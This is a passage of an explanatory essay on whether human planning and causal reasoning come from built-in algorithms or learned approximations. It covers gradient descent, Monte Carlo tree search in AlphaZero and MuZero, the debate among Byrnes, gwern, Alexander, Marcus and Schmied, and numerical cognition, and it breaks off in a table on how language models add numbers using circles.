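# Whether human planning and causal reasoning run on built-in algorithms or on learned approximations

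## The question, and how hand-coded search differs from a trained network

*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. Planning depends on causal reasoning, which is judging what causes what, because nobody can simulate the result of an action without some belief about its effects. Where these abilities come from remains unsettled. The human brain may contain a planning procedure before it has any experience, or a general ability to learn may produce something that works roughly like one.

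Artificial intelligence (AI) has examples of both arrangements. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, plans with a search procedure that engineers wrote. Training can also lead a neural network to act roughly as if it were searching, although nobody wrote a search procedure into it.

In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about the brain's algorithms, asked whether the network design behind the language model GPT-3 could ever reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the breadth of ability that a person has. He argued that some kinds of computation fit badly into a neural network, and gave the search in DeepMind's game programs as an example. (In 2023 he added a warning that readers should not assume he still agrees with the post.) In a 2020 discussion thread, a commenter replied that people, much like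 networks, find simple arithmetic hard. The commenter then asked whether human planning, if it is something like AlphaGo's search, is "coded in directly", as in AlphaGo, or whether the brain is more like a massive transformer that has learned through training to do something similar.

The commenter called these the smart way and the dumb way, and thought people pretty clearly do arithmetic and propositional logic (reasoning with "and", "or", "not" and "if") the dumb way. Planning and causal identification seemed more open. Causal identification means working out the effect of an action from data that also reflect other influences. For example, if patients who take a drug recover more often but are also younger, one has to work out how much the drug helped. The commenter's best guess was that brains have some good tricks, but that future engineers who fully understood the subject would still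 not call them optimal. The commenter gave no evidence for these guesses and was careful not to claim much. Working out what evidence could settle the question requires knowing what AlphaGo's search does and what training does to a network.

### Networks and gradient descent

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable connection strengths, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. It then passes the result to units in the next layer. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. In the simplest designs, a forward pass has a fixed number of steps, however hard the problem is.

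Gradient descent is the usual way to set a network's weights. Suppose a toy network with a single weight estimates how good a Go position is, where 1 stands for a win. It multiplies one feature of the board, 0.5, by its weight, 0.4, and returns 0.2. The game ends in a win, so the squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is −2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.8. The slope is negative, which means a larger weight would have made the error smaller. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.08 to 0.48, the estimate rises to 0.24, and the error falls to about 0.58. Real training adjusts millions or billions of weights together in this way, over a vast number of examples.

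The engineer supplies a measure of error, not a method for solving the problem. Training still has to form some method in the weights, which an engineer might not recognise. A forum post, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, describes training as tuning a hugely parallel computation, with perhaps 50 sequential steps, to give the best approximate answer it can within those limits. Search uses some of that limited computation, so the post argues that training may well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" instead. We can test this prediction only by looking inside trained networks.

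A transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a fixed stack of layers in which each position, such as a word in a text, can draw on information from the others. GPT-3 had 96 layers. Because the number of layers is fixed, a transformer cannot keep computing for as long as a problem requires within one pass through its layers. A language model can partly get around this limit by writing down intermediate results, which become input to the next pass. A recurrent network can get around it by feeding its internal state back in and repeating the same computation many times.

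### How Monte Carlo tree search picks a move

Hand-coded search, by contrast, follows a method that someone could write out on paper. Its difficulty is the number of possibilities. K options at each of N successive choices give K to the power N sequences, so a player who weighs 30 moves at each of 10 turns faces about 590 trillion. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) examines only a small part of the tree of possible sequences and uses earlier results to choose which part to examine next.

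AlphaGo combined such a search with two kinds of network (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). A policy network proposes moves, and a value network estimates how good a position is. Its successor, AlphaZero, uses a single network for both jobs (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). AlphaZero's search runs many simulations, each of which goes through the same four operations.

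It begins with selection. The program starts at the current position and follows the tree it has built so far, at each point taking the move with the highest score. The score is

Q + cP√N/(1 + n)

where Q is the average result of the simulations that have already gone through the move, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, n is the number of times that simulations have tried it, N is the number of tries for all the moves at that position together, and c is a constant that sets how much exploring matters. Q favours moves that have done well. The other term favours moves that the network likes and the search has neglected, and it shrinks as n grows.

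Suppose c is 1, 100 simulations have passed through a position, and results run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| Move | Q | P | n | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.5 | 80 | 0.5 × 10/81 = 0.06 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.3 | 9 | 0.3 × 10/10 = 0.30 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.2 | 11 | 0.2 × 10/12 = 0.17 | 0.47 |

The search explores B next, although A has the better record, because nine tries are too few to rule B out. Setting c to 1 just keeps the arithmetic simple. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, used 1.25 plus a slowly growing amount that reaches about 0.005 after 100 simulations, and the search would still choose B with that setting.

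When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program expands the tree by adding the position, together with the network's probabilities for the moves available there. The program then evaluates the position. AlphaGo did part of this by playing the game out to its end with quick moves drawn partly at random, which is where the name Monte Carlo comes from. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero dropped these playouts (*Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum*, 2019) and take the estimate from the network alone, but their search is still called Monte Carlo.

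The last operation is the backup, which carries the new estimate back along the path and updates the average of each move. If the simulation through B returns a poor 0.10, B's average becomes (9 × 0.40 + 0.10)/10 = 0.37 and its count 10. B still has the highest score, about 0.64, but a second result of 0.10 would lower that score to 0.60, and the search would go back to A. In a two-player game, the program also has to reverse the estimate at alternate levels, because what is good for one side is bad for the other.

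When time runs out, AlphaZero chooses its move by the visit counts. In the example, it would most likely play A, with its 80 visits, even if B is next in line to be explored. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, says that the network's move probabilities control how broad the tree grows and its value estimates control how deep the tree has to go. This makes the search highly selective. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searches 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for the conventional program Stockfish.

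Training then carries the results of the search back into the network. AlphaZero plays against itself from random initial weights, and gradient descent reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

in which z is the result of the game and v is the network's forecast of it. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities, p, towards the proportions in which the search visited the moves, π. The last term keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large (its c has nothing to do with the c in the selection score). After the two disappointing tries of B, the search has visited A 80 times in 102, so training pushes the network's probability for A from 0.5 up towards 0.78. The next time a similar position turns up, a single forward pass will give some of what the search took 102 simulations to find. This is amortized planning: the machine does the expensive search during training and afterwards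 has much of the answer at hand.

### What engineers wrote and what training supplied

Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero learned *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, with no knowledge of the domain except the rules. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought this description misleading. His *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) points out that DeepMind's programmers built the tree search into every version of the system, and that no version learned it from data. Marcus treats cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate formats for representing the world, innate knowledge, and experience, where "innate" means acquired independently of learning. AlphaZero has a good deal in the first three categories, where a true blank slate would have almost nothing.

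In the same paper, Marcus doubts that people have Monte Carlo tree search wired in, even though he believes that humans are born with a great deal of mental machinery. He argues that a person can learn many games without special equipment for any of them. This is strong evidence against an inborn device for Go, but much weaker evidence against an inborn procedure for looking ahead that would work in any game and outside games too.

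Engineers can hand-code some parts of a planner, and training can supply others. A planner needs a world model, which is an internal representation of what each action leads to. It also needs an operation that runs the model forward, some control over what to simulate next, a way to evaluate the results, and a rule for choosing an action. AlphaZero and MuZero, the system that Schrittwieser and colleagues built two years later, differ in which of these parts are hand-coded and which are learned.

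| Part of the planner | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Hand-coded rules of the game | Learned |
| Running the model forward | Hand-coded | Hand-coded steps through the learned model |
| Control of what to simulate | Hand-coded formula, using learned probabilities and values | The same |
| Evaluation of results | Learned, except that the rules score finished games | Learned |
| Choice of action | Hand-coded, from visit counts | The same |

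The first row involves both planning and causal reasoning. AlphaZero was given a perfect model of what each move does. MuZero had to learn the effects of actions from experience, but this was relatively easy because it could act and observe the results. People often have to learn from much messier data about other people's actions.

Even the rules that control a search can be learned. *Learning to search with MCTSnets* describes a network structured like a tree search that learns, by gradient descent, where to search, what to evaluate and how to back up the results. In small searches on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, the learned rules did significantly better than ordinary Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Engineers still chose the tree structure. So the question of whether the brain has a built-in planning algorithm may have no single answer. For example, the genome might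 provide a way to run a world model forward, while the model itself and most of the control come from experience.

### Origin and efficiency

A built-in algorithm is a procedure that a designer, or in a brain the genome, has fixed before any learning from experience. A learned approximation is a procedure, or just a mapping from situations to answers, that a general learner picked up from experience and that roughly does what the built-in algorithm would do. This difference in origin is separate from how efficiently the machinery runs the algorithm, though the commenter's "smart way" and "dumb way" combine the two. AlphaGo's search is both hand-written and fast, while the imagined transformer's search is learned and probably inefficient. Byrnes guessed, with low confidence, that a generic recurrent network that had learned MCTS might run it a million times less efficiently than DeepMind's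 code, because the network would be imitating a different kind of machine.

However, a procedure's origin doesn't determine how efficiently it runs. Programmers wrote every line of an old console game, but a modern laptop runs it through an emulator, which wastes a lot of computation. MCTSnets show the reverse, a learned procedure running on a network that suits it. Similarly, evolution could have built in a planning procedure that runs inefficiently on slow neurons, or a child could learn one that the cortex runs very efficiently. The commenter's guess about good but suboptimal tricks concerns efficiency, and it would hold whether the brain's procedures were built in or learned. Much of the evidence also bears on only origin or only efficiency. For example, people's slowness at mental arithmetic is evidence about efficiency, and doesn't by itself show how they acquired the procedure.

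The layout of the network also complicates the distinction between built-in and learned algorithms. As the commenter observed, gradient descent will not turn a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, into a transformer, so an engineer has to choose the transformer before training it. The commenter also thought that some future layout might carry out MCTS much more easily than present ones do. Likewise, a genome could specify a brain that learns to plan easily without specifying how to plan. The resulting procedure would be learned by the definitions above, but a brain with a different layout might have needed far more experience to learn it, or might never have learned it.

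### Four ways to reach a good plan

Suppose a woman has three errands in different parts of town and finds a short route between them. She could do the errands in six possible orders, and four different mental processes could have produced her choice.

She may have an algorithm wired in by the genome, a circuit that runs through sequences of actions and compares how they end. She would have learned the map of the town from experience, and perhaps a feel for which orders are worth considering, but she would not have had to learn how to look ahead. Or she may have learned the algorithm itself. In that case, years of getting about, playing and fetching things have shaped the connections in her brain until it does something like a search, much as training shapes a transformer. She could not report the steps in either case. The two are hard to tell apart in an adult. Kuperwajs and colleagues remark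 that planning is an internal process nobody can observe directly, so researchers mostly fit models to people's choices, and a good fit to an adult's choices doesn't show whether the adult was born with the algorithm.

Or she may have followed a procedure that she learned and carried out consciously, writing down the six orders, adding up the distances for each and taking the smallest sum. School arithmetic works this way, and Byrnes noted in the thread that a person can learn to do MCTS like this too, as with any other algorithm. This kind of learning differs from a slow change of connections over thousands of trials, because a few minutes of instruction can be enough. Whatever ability lets people hold an instruction in mind and follow it may have yet another origin.

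Or she may not have planned at all, and simply repeated the order that worked when she did the same errands last week. A stored answer like this can look just like foresight until something changes. If a road closes, someone who looks ahead can adjust at once, whereas someone acting purely from habit has to fail first. Experimenters use changes of this kind to tell planning from habit, but Kuperwajs and colleagues cite an argument that more sophisticated forms of habit learning can also produce behaviour that looks like planning.

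Real decisions can combine search with learned estimates. *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time* (2015), a commentary on an experiment by Huys and colleagues, describes people who had to plan sequences of three to five moves, in which a few transitions lost them 70 points and one earned them 140. Without being told how to plan, they cut off branches that began badly, broke long sequences into shorter ones, and reused earlier solutions, which computer scientists call memoization. A person can also look a few steps ahead and then rely on a stored sense of how good the resulting situation is. Similarly, when an AlphaZero simulation reaches a new position, the program uses the network's value estimate instead of playing out the rest of the game.

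## The main views and their strongest arguments

Everyone in this debate accepts that people learn most of what they know. They disagree about how much of the ability to plan has to be in place before learning starts. Byrnes argued that the brain comes with its own kind of search. The pseudonymous writer gwern and the essayist Scott Alexander thought that general learning could produce the entire ability. Others take a middle position and think that the brain starts with a learner and a few useful biases, and that planning comes later, partly from other people. Most of these arguments appeared in essays and comment threads, and their authors hedged them heavily.

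### A built-in search that isn't tree search

The argument in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* starts with how slowly a learned algorithm might run. A recurrent network can in principle run any algorithm, and Byrnes imagined training an ordinary one until it discovered Monte Carlo tree search. He thought it would have only one way to run the search. It would have to use the multiplications that graphics chips carry out in parallel to imitate a serial computer, which does one thing after another, and then use that imitation computer to run a tree search that engineers would normally spread over many processors. Byrnes guessed that this would be a million times slower, which would follow if each of the two stages slowed the search a thousandfold. Computers that doubled in speed every two years would take 40 years to make that up. But Byrnes hadn't measured the slowdown, and he thought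 it a big "if" whether gradient descent would find tree search at all.

On this reasoning, a brain that plans quickly probably has machinery suited to the job. The commenter meant to answer this with a comparison to human arithmetic. Multiplying even tiny matrices (grids of numbers) in one's head is far harder than driving a car, though it takes much less computation. Byrnes replied that people have no low-level access to their own brains. GPT-3 runs largely on matrix multiplications, but it would still do badly if someone asked it, in words, to work through one of its own layers. This reply seems right, because we can infer little about what a person's neurons do efficiently from what she finds hard to do deliberately.

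Byrnes proposed a search through generative models instead of tree search. By "generative model" he means a piece of knowledge that predicts what else will be true if it applies. A program can recognise handwritten digits this way by keeping a model of how each digit looks, checking how well each of the ten accounts for the image, and choosing the best. He thinks the cortex has an enormous number of such models and can combine them. "Purple" and "jar" combine easily because their predictions don't conflict, whereas "stationary" and "dancing" can't both be true of the same thing at once. The models pass messages that strengthen or weaken each other until a consistent set dominates.

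Byrnes gives the example of a banana blanket. Someone who hears the phrase spends a couple of seconds finding the combination of models that best fits both the words and her other beliefs. She probably ends up imagining a blanket with pictures of bananas on it, rather than one made of peel. According to Byrnes, planning works the same way. Suppose she wants to get a book into a nearly full bag. She looks for a scene in which the book is in the bag, the bag hasn't torn and nothing else has been squashed. Once she finds one, she fills in the movements and carries them out.

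Byrnes's planner starts with the desired result and looks for a whole scene that contains it, whereas AlphaZero starts from the present position and searches forward one move at a time. Longer plans won't fit into a single search by Byrnes's planner, so he added other built-in abilities, such as grouping several steps into one unit and learning from reward which ways of thinking are useful.

Byrnes gave several reasons for thinking that people search like this. They often do better if they keep looking, as when a camouflaged animal becomes visible after a minute of staring. It's also easier to learn to predict the result of an action than to learn which action will produce a given result. A student can learn what happens when she differentiates both sides of an equation, but a model that immediately gave the first step of any proof would be far too complicated. And people can pick up a new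 concept from one or two good explanations, because they build it from models they already have.

Byrnes suspected that GPT-3 had learned to approximate this process, with each layer doing roughly one round of message passing. GPT-3 would then have a learned approximation of an algorithm built into the cortex. He expected the approximation to fail outside the range of its training data, to need far more examples than the cortex to form a new concept, and to stop after the equivalent of perhaps the first 100 milliseconds of human thought. The time limit has since mattered less than he expected, because language models can write out intermediate steps.

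Byrnes thought that causality is probably not built in. A child who remembers swinging her foot, touching the ball and seeing it fly off has something close to the belief that kicking makes the ball fly, especially if she also remembers a time when she didn't kick and the ball stayed put. He added that he was less confident about all of this than he sounded. Such memories are a good guide to causes when the child decides for herself when to kick, but a worse one for things she can only watch. A falling barometer often comes before a storm, and a steady one usually doesn't, so memories of the same kind would suggest that barometers cause storms. Byrnes's account therefore needs something more, either built in or learned, to tell causation from correlation.

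### General learning may be enough

gwern answered in the same discussion that tree search was a poor example, because researchers had already put it into networks without a ruinous slowdown. TreeQN, for instance, is a network that constructs a tree of imagined futures and plans over it, in a form that gradient descent can train. When Byrnes looked at the code, he noticed that its designers had added operations specifically for handling trees. Even so, he gave up the general claim. His corrected version is that for any particular network design, there are some kinds of computation that it can do only at an exorbitant cost. This is much weaker, since a different design might do the same computation cheaply. TreeQN therefore counts against Byrnes on efficiency, but it has little bearing on origin, because people put the tree there.

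gwern also doubted that a network needs a tree at all. AlphaZero's trained network is very strong even when it plays without searching. gwern thought that the search mainly catches the odd blind spot, where a move that looks good turns out badly a few moves later. Given perhaps ten to a thousand times more computing power, gwern was willing to bet, a larger version of MuZero's network could do on its own anything that MuZero does with its search. Training a fast network to reproduce a slow procedure's answers, as AlphaZero's training does, is called distillation.

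A network can store much of what a search finds. But AlphaZero's network learned from a search that engineers wrote, so a brain that worked this way would also need something to learn from. If that were a built-in planning procedure, Byrnes would be right that the brain needs one. But the brain could also learn from a lot of trial and error, or from other people.

gwern's broader view concerns budgets. Hand-written structure, which gwern calls symbolic, gets good results early and cheaply but then stops improving. Networks with little built-in structure start off worse and keep getting better, so with enough computing power they eventually pull ahead. It isn't obvious which side of that crossing a child is on. A child has a very large network but hears and reads far fewer words than a language model does in training. Having little experience favours built-in structure, and evolution had hundreds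 of millions of years in which to develop some. gwern's own guess was that the brain contains no discrete tree either. It runs forward once for a first impression and then loops for slower thinking.

Alexander made a similar case about world models in 2022, in an argument with Gary Marcus. Marcus had collected questions about everyday situations that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, which he took to show that neither had a model of the world. Alexander replied that people have world models only in the sense that their messy habits of thought, when they work well, come close to one. He put the same questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Five-year-olds reason worse than adults, but they aren't missing a part of the brain. Alexander suggested that the brain begins by predicting patterns, builds more abstract patterns on them, and ends up with something that looks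 like a world model or formal logic.

One child's answers are weak evidence, but Alexander had other reasons. After an injury, one part of the brain can often take over from another. Literate people also use much the same region for reading, although writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a reading region. Both facts suggest that what an area does depends partly on which inputs and outputs it is near. He thought evolution had enough time to enlarge the brain in the five million years or so since humans and chimpanzees separated, but not to invent a fundamentally new design. He also pointed out that GPT-3 had roughly 100 times as many adjustable weights as GPT-2 and reasoned better. A human brain might have the equivalent of a thousand times more than GPT-3, though Alexander himself called that estimate irresponsible. He ended up close to 50-50 on whether the brain's world-modelling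 arises this way.

Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), replied that he had offered evidence and never claimed proof. He argued that very few scientific projects had ever had such large budgets, so researchers should seriously consider alternatives if the resulting systems still reasoned unreliably. He put the chance that AI would need a paradigm shift at 90%, and the chance that it would need symbol manipulation, such as storing and comparing explicit propositions, at 80%. He took Alexander's figures to be 60% and 34%, but Alexander had bundled each forecast with others, so these are upper limits on Alexander's own estimates.

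The particular mistakes matter less now that language models have improved so much, and neither forecast is about brains. A machine could learn to reason in a way that no child does. Marcus dismissed the part of the exchange most relevant to people. Alexander had described interviews by the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, in which Uzbek peasants declined to draw conclusions about places they had never seen, even when Luria gave them all the premises. Marcus objected that AGI doesn't have to copy human failings. That is a fair point about AI, but those failings are some of the best evidence of how people reason, and Marcus allowed in the same note that errors can show whether something is a good model of human thinking.

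### A built-in learner with a learned planner

In 2025 Byrnes restated his view in different terms, describing the whole cortex as more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. He thinks the cortex has a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack, and he guesses that a machine with the same core could learn to think at a human level on something like a single gaming graphics card. One reader objected that brains are odd evidence for a simple core because they are messier than language models. Byrnes accepts that nobody knows how the cortex's algorithm works.

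Byrnes has in mind more than an algorithm for learning, so his view differs from the view that general learning is enough. He divides a learning system into a store of information, an algorithm that updates the store, and an algorithm that queries it. In a language model, the weights are the store, backpropagation (the calculation behind gradient descent) updates it, and a forward pass queries it. In another system, the query could be a tree search. He was writing about AI, but the same division helps explain his view of the brain. The genome would supply the updating and querying algorithms, and experience would fill the store. He has also written that step-by-step rollouts, in which one imagines a sequence of actions a moment at a time, aren't part of the brain's "source code", although people may learn to do them.

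Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the other half of his theory. The learning part of the brain, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds a world model, generates plans and predicts how well they will work. A mostly hard-wired steering part, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the rewards and other signals that determine what the learning part learns. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes uses the same division to explain what people want. He describes innate drives as circuits in the steering part, and a desire as a learned concept that was active immediately before a reward.

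A small built-in bias can help a capable learner learn a lot. Asterisk cites a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, in which an infant starts with a detector for one object setting another in motion. The object that causes the motion is often a hand, so the detector gives the infant examples to learn what hands look like. People also tend to look towards hands, so an infant who can already find faces can use hands to work out which way someone is looking. The infant needs no inborn concept of a hand or of a gaze. Planning might start in a similar way. For example, if making things happen felt rewarding, a child would spend a lot of time finding out what her actions do.

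O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, proposes that the neocortex learns from errors in its predictions, and he treats this as a general-purpose method that could scale to human-level intelligence. If he is right, we would know how the brain updates its stored information, but not whether it also has a built-in way of using that information to plan.

### Planning as something people pick up from each other

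Elias Schmied gives learning an even larger role in *Social agency*. He thinks that human planning is a collection of separate behaviours that people learn socially. On this view, a teenager who looks at colleges near the end of school is mostly doing what people in her position normally do, though she may seem to be pursuing a long-term goal. Schmied says that many people who think about AI instead assume that reflexes grow into rules of thumb, and rules of thumb into a general planning algorithm. He wrote the piece in January 2023, when by his own account he barely knew the relevant fields, and published it three years later with some additions.

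Schmied criticises Byrnes's example of someone who likes a Swedish cake called *prinsesstårta* and orders one well in advance. Byrnes treats this as planning with a world model. Schmied thinks the person vividly imagines only eating the cake, and has separately learned a story that if you order food, it will come. His argument is about credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action led to a reward. If the cake comes a week after the order, the person has done hundreds of other things in between, and it's hard to see how her brain could learn from the reward that ordering was what mattered. Schmied thinks her brain never solves this problem. In his view, some ways of acting happened to work and brought people status, so others copied them, and over thousands of years culture accumulated behaviour that looks like the work of a general planner.

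Credit assignment is a serious problem for anyone learning from rewards alone, but a world model avoids much of it. The customer can learn on one occasion that an order brings a confirmation, and on another that a courier brings a parcel, with only a short wait each time. If she can combine these facts, she can plan the whole sequence without ever having been rewarded for it. Schmied asks how the brain could have learned the higher-level facts. People learn many of them from others, but hearing that bakeries deliver is different from copying somebody's plan.

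His other arguments are less persuasive. He reports that when he watches himself think, he finds only simple patterns triggered by his immediate thoughts, but people can't observe most of what their brains do. He also says his theory is simpler because it leaves out the planning process, but it then needs a large stock of learned behaviours and a long cultural history to explain them.

Readers of the essay came up with cases where there is nobody to copy. One was sure of getting better at solitaire alone in a locked room, given only a pack of cards and the rules. Schmied agreed, but said that anything without such quick feedback is too hard to learn that way. Another reader described planning for a UK visa, which involved choosing the right type, working out when to apply to fit in other travel, asking a supervisor about graduating on a particular day, and estimating the odds from previous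 applications on Reddit. Schmied replied that the reader had absorbed facts and methods like these out of a wish to be a diligent person who knows how to do things. That may well explain why the reader knew them, but it doesn't explain how the reader combined them into a plan for a set of dates that probably nobody else had faced.

A reader who liked the essay suggested that planning is partly learned and partly innate. The reader doubted that brains have a built-in version of MCTS, because chess players learn from other people to look several moves ahead and then improve by seeing what works. But the reader thought people are probably born able to change their world model to fit an imaginary situation and see what follows. Schmied accepted that people do this, though he thought the model is mainly of social stories rather than the physical world.

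Schmied's caveats make his view less extreme than his slogans suggest. He accepts that someone can imagine how a dream job would feel and work backwards to the steps that lead there, but he thinks social stories come first and fairly general planning grows out of them. Byrnes thinks that human social instincts can create a desire to imitate, so a child whose classmates take up skateboarding may start wanting to skateboard. The two may disagree mainly about what happens in the brain when someone makes a new plan, and less about why people adopt plans.

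In his 2026 additions, Schmied writes that language models now pursue goals through complicated coding tasks and break them into smaller ones. He says they do this by imitating human planning, with further training to reinforce the patterns that work, and that nobody found a sophisticated planning algorithm to give them. This is good evidence that planning can come from imitation and reward. But the people who wrote the training text already knew how to plan, so the models, like AlphaZero's network, learned from something that could already plan.

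### Where the views part

These disagreements turn on several questions that evidence could help to answer:

- Are arithmetic and propositional logic as plainly learned as the commenter in 2020 assumed? If they depend on built-in procedures too, they are poor examples of what purely learned thinking looks like.
- How much does a network lose when it has to plan without a hand-coded search? The less it loses, and the more cheaply a larger network can make up the difference, the weaker Byrnes's original argument from cost becomes.
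- What forms inside a network that has to learn to plan? Training might produce look-ahead, or only a very good sense of which moves tend to work.
- When people plan, do they step forward through possible actions, search for a whole scene that fits the goal, or reuse a familiar pattern? These methods should lead to different mistakes, and to different behaviour when something changes.
- Can people combine facts that they learned separately into a plan that nobody has shown them? Schmied's theory makes this hard to explain. He also expects that an animal as clever as a human, but with weaker social rewards, would never develop general planning, so planning in less social animals would count against him.
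- Does the brain have circuits that play out possible futures, and do they work before an animal has had much practice at planning?
- Do infants recognise causes before they could have learned to, and can a general learner get from sequences of events to beliefs about what causes what?
- How much of a planner could the genome specify, and how much could it leave to a learning algorithm and a few well-chosen rewards?

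## Arithmetic in people and in trained networks

The commenter in 2020 thought that people clearly do arithmetic "the dumb way". If this means that people have to learn arithmetic, it is right about exact calculation, although children build that skill on a rough sense of number that they probably don't have to learn. Whether people's way of doing arithmetic is inefficient is harder to judge.

### The rough sense of number and exact counting

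Infants who can't yet talk, and many animals, can keep track of a few objects and roughly compare larger quantities. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, tested adults who speak Mundurukú, which has no words for numbers beyond five. They could compare and add large numbers approximately, but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers larger than four or five. According to Discover's *Counting Without Numbers*, they did almost as well as French speakers at estimating with sets of up to 80 objects. Stanislas Dehaene, a neuroscientist who worked on the study, is inclined to see this rough sense of quantity as "part of the endowment of humanity and of many animals". The people tested had years of practice at judging quantities, so their results alone can't show that the sense is inborn, and the results from infants are better evidence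 for that.

The rough sense of number seems to work by ratios. *Log or linear?* found that Mundurukú of all ages map numbers onto space logarithmically, so 1 is as far from 2 as 5 is from 10. Western adults spaced numerals evenly, but used the logarithmic scale for quantities shown under conditions that discouraged counting. Schooling therefore seems to add a second way of handling numbers without replacing the first.

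Researchers disagree about whether exact number requires number words. *The relation between language and arithmetic in bilinguals* argues that people learn exact quantities through language, which continues to influence their calculations long afterwards. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports mixed results. Children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, Australian languages without exact words for high numbers, did as well as English-speaking children from Melbourne on exact-number tasks that could be solved without language. The Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa speakers used spatial strategies, while the Melbourne children relied on words. The Pirahã, an Amazonian group with no exact number words at all, managed several such tasks but had trouble with larger sets and with memorizing. Number words may be a very useful tool for exact number, but not the only one.

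Some descriptions of these languages have also been wrong. Earlier accounts listed only five or ten number terms in Awetý, another Amazonian language. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) found a shared counting system with twenty terms.

### How adults calculate

Adults who went to school know the answers to many single-digit problems by heart. Someone who hears "7 × 8" may recall 56, or may mistakenly say 54, the answer to the neighbouring problem 6 × 9. But most people can't memorise the answers to all multi-digit problems, as *Cognitive and Neural Differences in Exact and Approximate Arithmetic* points out, so they have to work out the rest in steps. To add 36 and 59, someone might add 6 and 9 to get 15, keep the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which makes 95.

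This is hard because each stage produces a partial result that she has to hold in mind. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* reviews experiments in which people calculate while doing a second task. Mental arithmetic depends mainly on the system that controls attention and the one that briefly stores words and sounds, and carrying or borrowing puts more load on both. Language also helps people hold on to exact quantities. In *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2011) found that keeping people's capacity for language busy interfered with their representation of exact numbers.

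Some people instead calculate by imagining an abacus, a frame of beads in which each column stands for a decimal place. They learn on a real abacus and later move the beads in their heads. Priyanshi Somani, the reigning Mental Calculation World Champion in 2011, used this method at age 11. Michael Frank, who also led the work on verbal interference, and David Barner studied children in India who use it. They concluded in *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012) that the children hold the abacus in visual working memory as a series of columns. Consistent with this, the children did much worse when numbers had more than three digits, and so needed more than three columns, but had no clear limit on how many numbers they could add, according to Discover's *A Mental Abacus Lets Math Whizzes Bypass Language*.

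Experiments with distractions also suggest that abacus users rely on images. *A comparison of mental arithmetic performance in time and frequency domains* describes a study by Hatano and colleagues, which found that the more skilled the user, the less a verbal task disturbed memory for digits and the more a visual task did. In an experiment reviewed in *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans*, experts added ten numbers of three to five digits each while answering simple questions. Answering did not slow them down or cause more errors unless the questions were mathematical.

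Two people can therefore learn to do the same sum using different mental abilities, one with words and the other with imagined beads. Neither language nor visual memory evolved for addition. How well a learned procedure works may depend a lot on which existing abilities it can use.

### What slow mental arithmetic implies about the brain

The commenter cited the mental abacus as an example of waste, because even the best training method they knew of has to use the ability to make fine movements in space just to multiply and add. That seems a fair description of what people do deliberately. But Byrnes's point about low-level access applies here too, and the figures for one language model show how large the gap can be.

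In each of the 28 layers of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, one step multiplies a list of 4,096 signal strengths by a grid of 4,096 by 16,384 weights, which takes 67 million multiplications. Yet *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that GPT-J gets only 80.5% of sums right when it adds two numbers from 0 to 99. The multiplications are fast and accurate, but they operate on internal signals, and the model can't apply them directly to the numbers in the question.

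Similarly, a person can't use her visual system to multiply 36 by 59 unless she learns to put the problem in a form it can handle, as abacus users do for some problems. So her slowness at arithmetic is also poor evidence about whether her brain has an efficient way to plan.

### Addition by rotation

Neural networks trained by gradient descent can learn a method of addition that schools don't teach. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described one such method in small transformers that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence of the same method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three language models trained on general text.

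These models represent a number as a position on several circles at once, and also as a position along a line. (A circle and a line together make a helix, the shape of a spring.) The four main circles repeat after 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle that repeats after 10, each step of one covers 36 degrees, so the angle gives the last digit. To add two numbers, a model in effect adds their angles. For 36 + 59, it would go like this:

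| Repeats after | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 195 |

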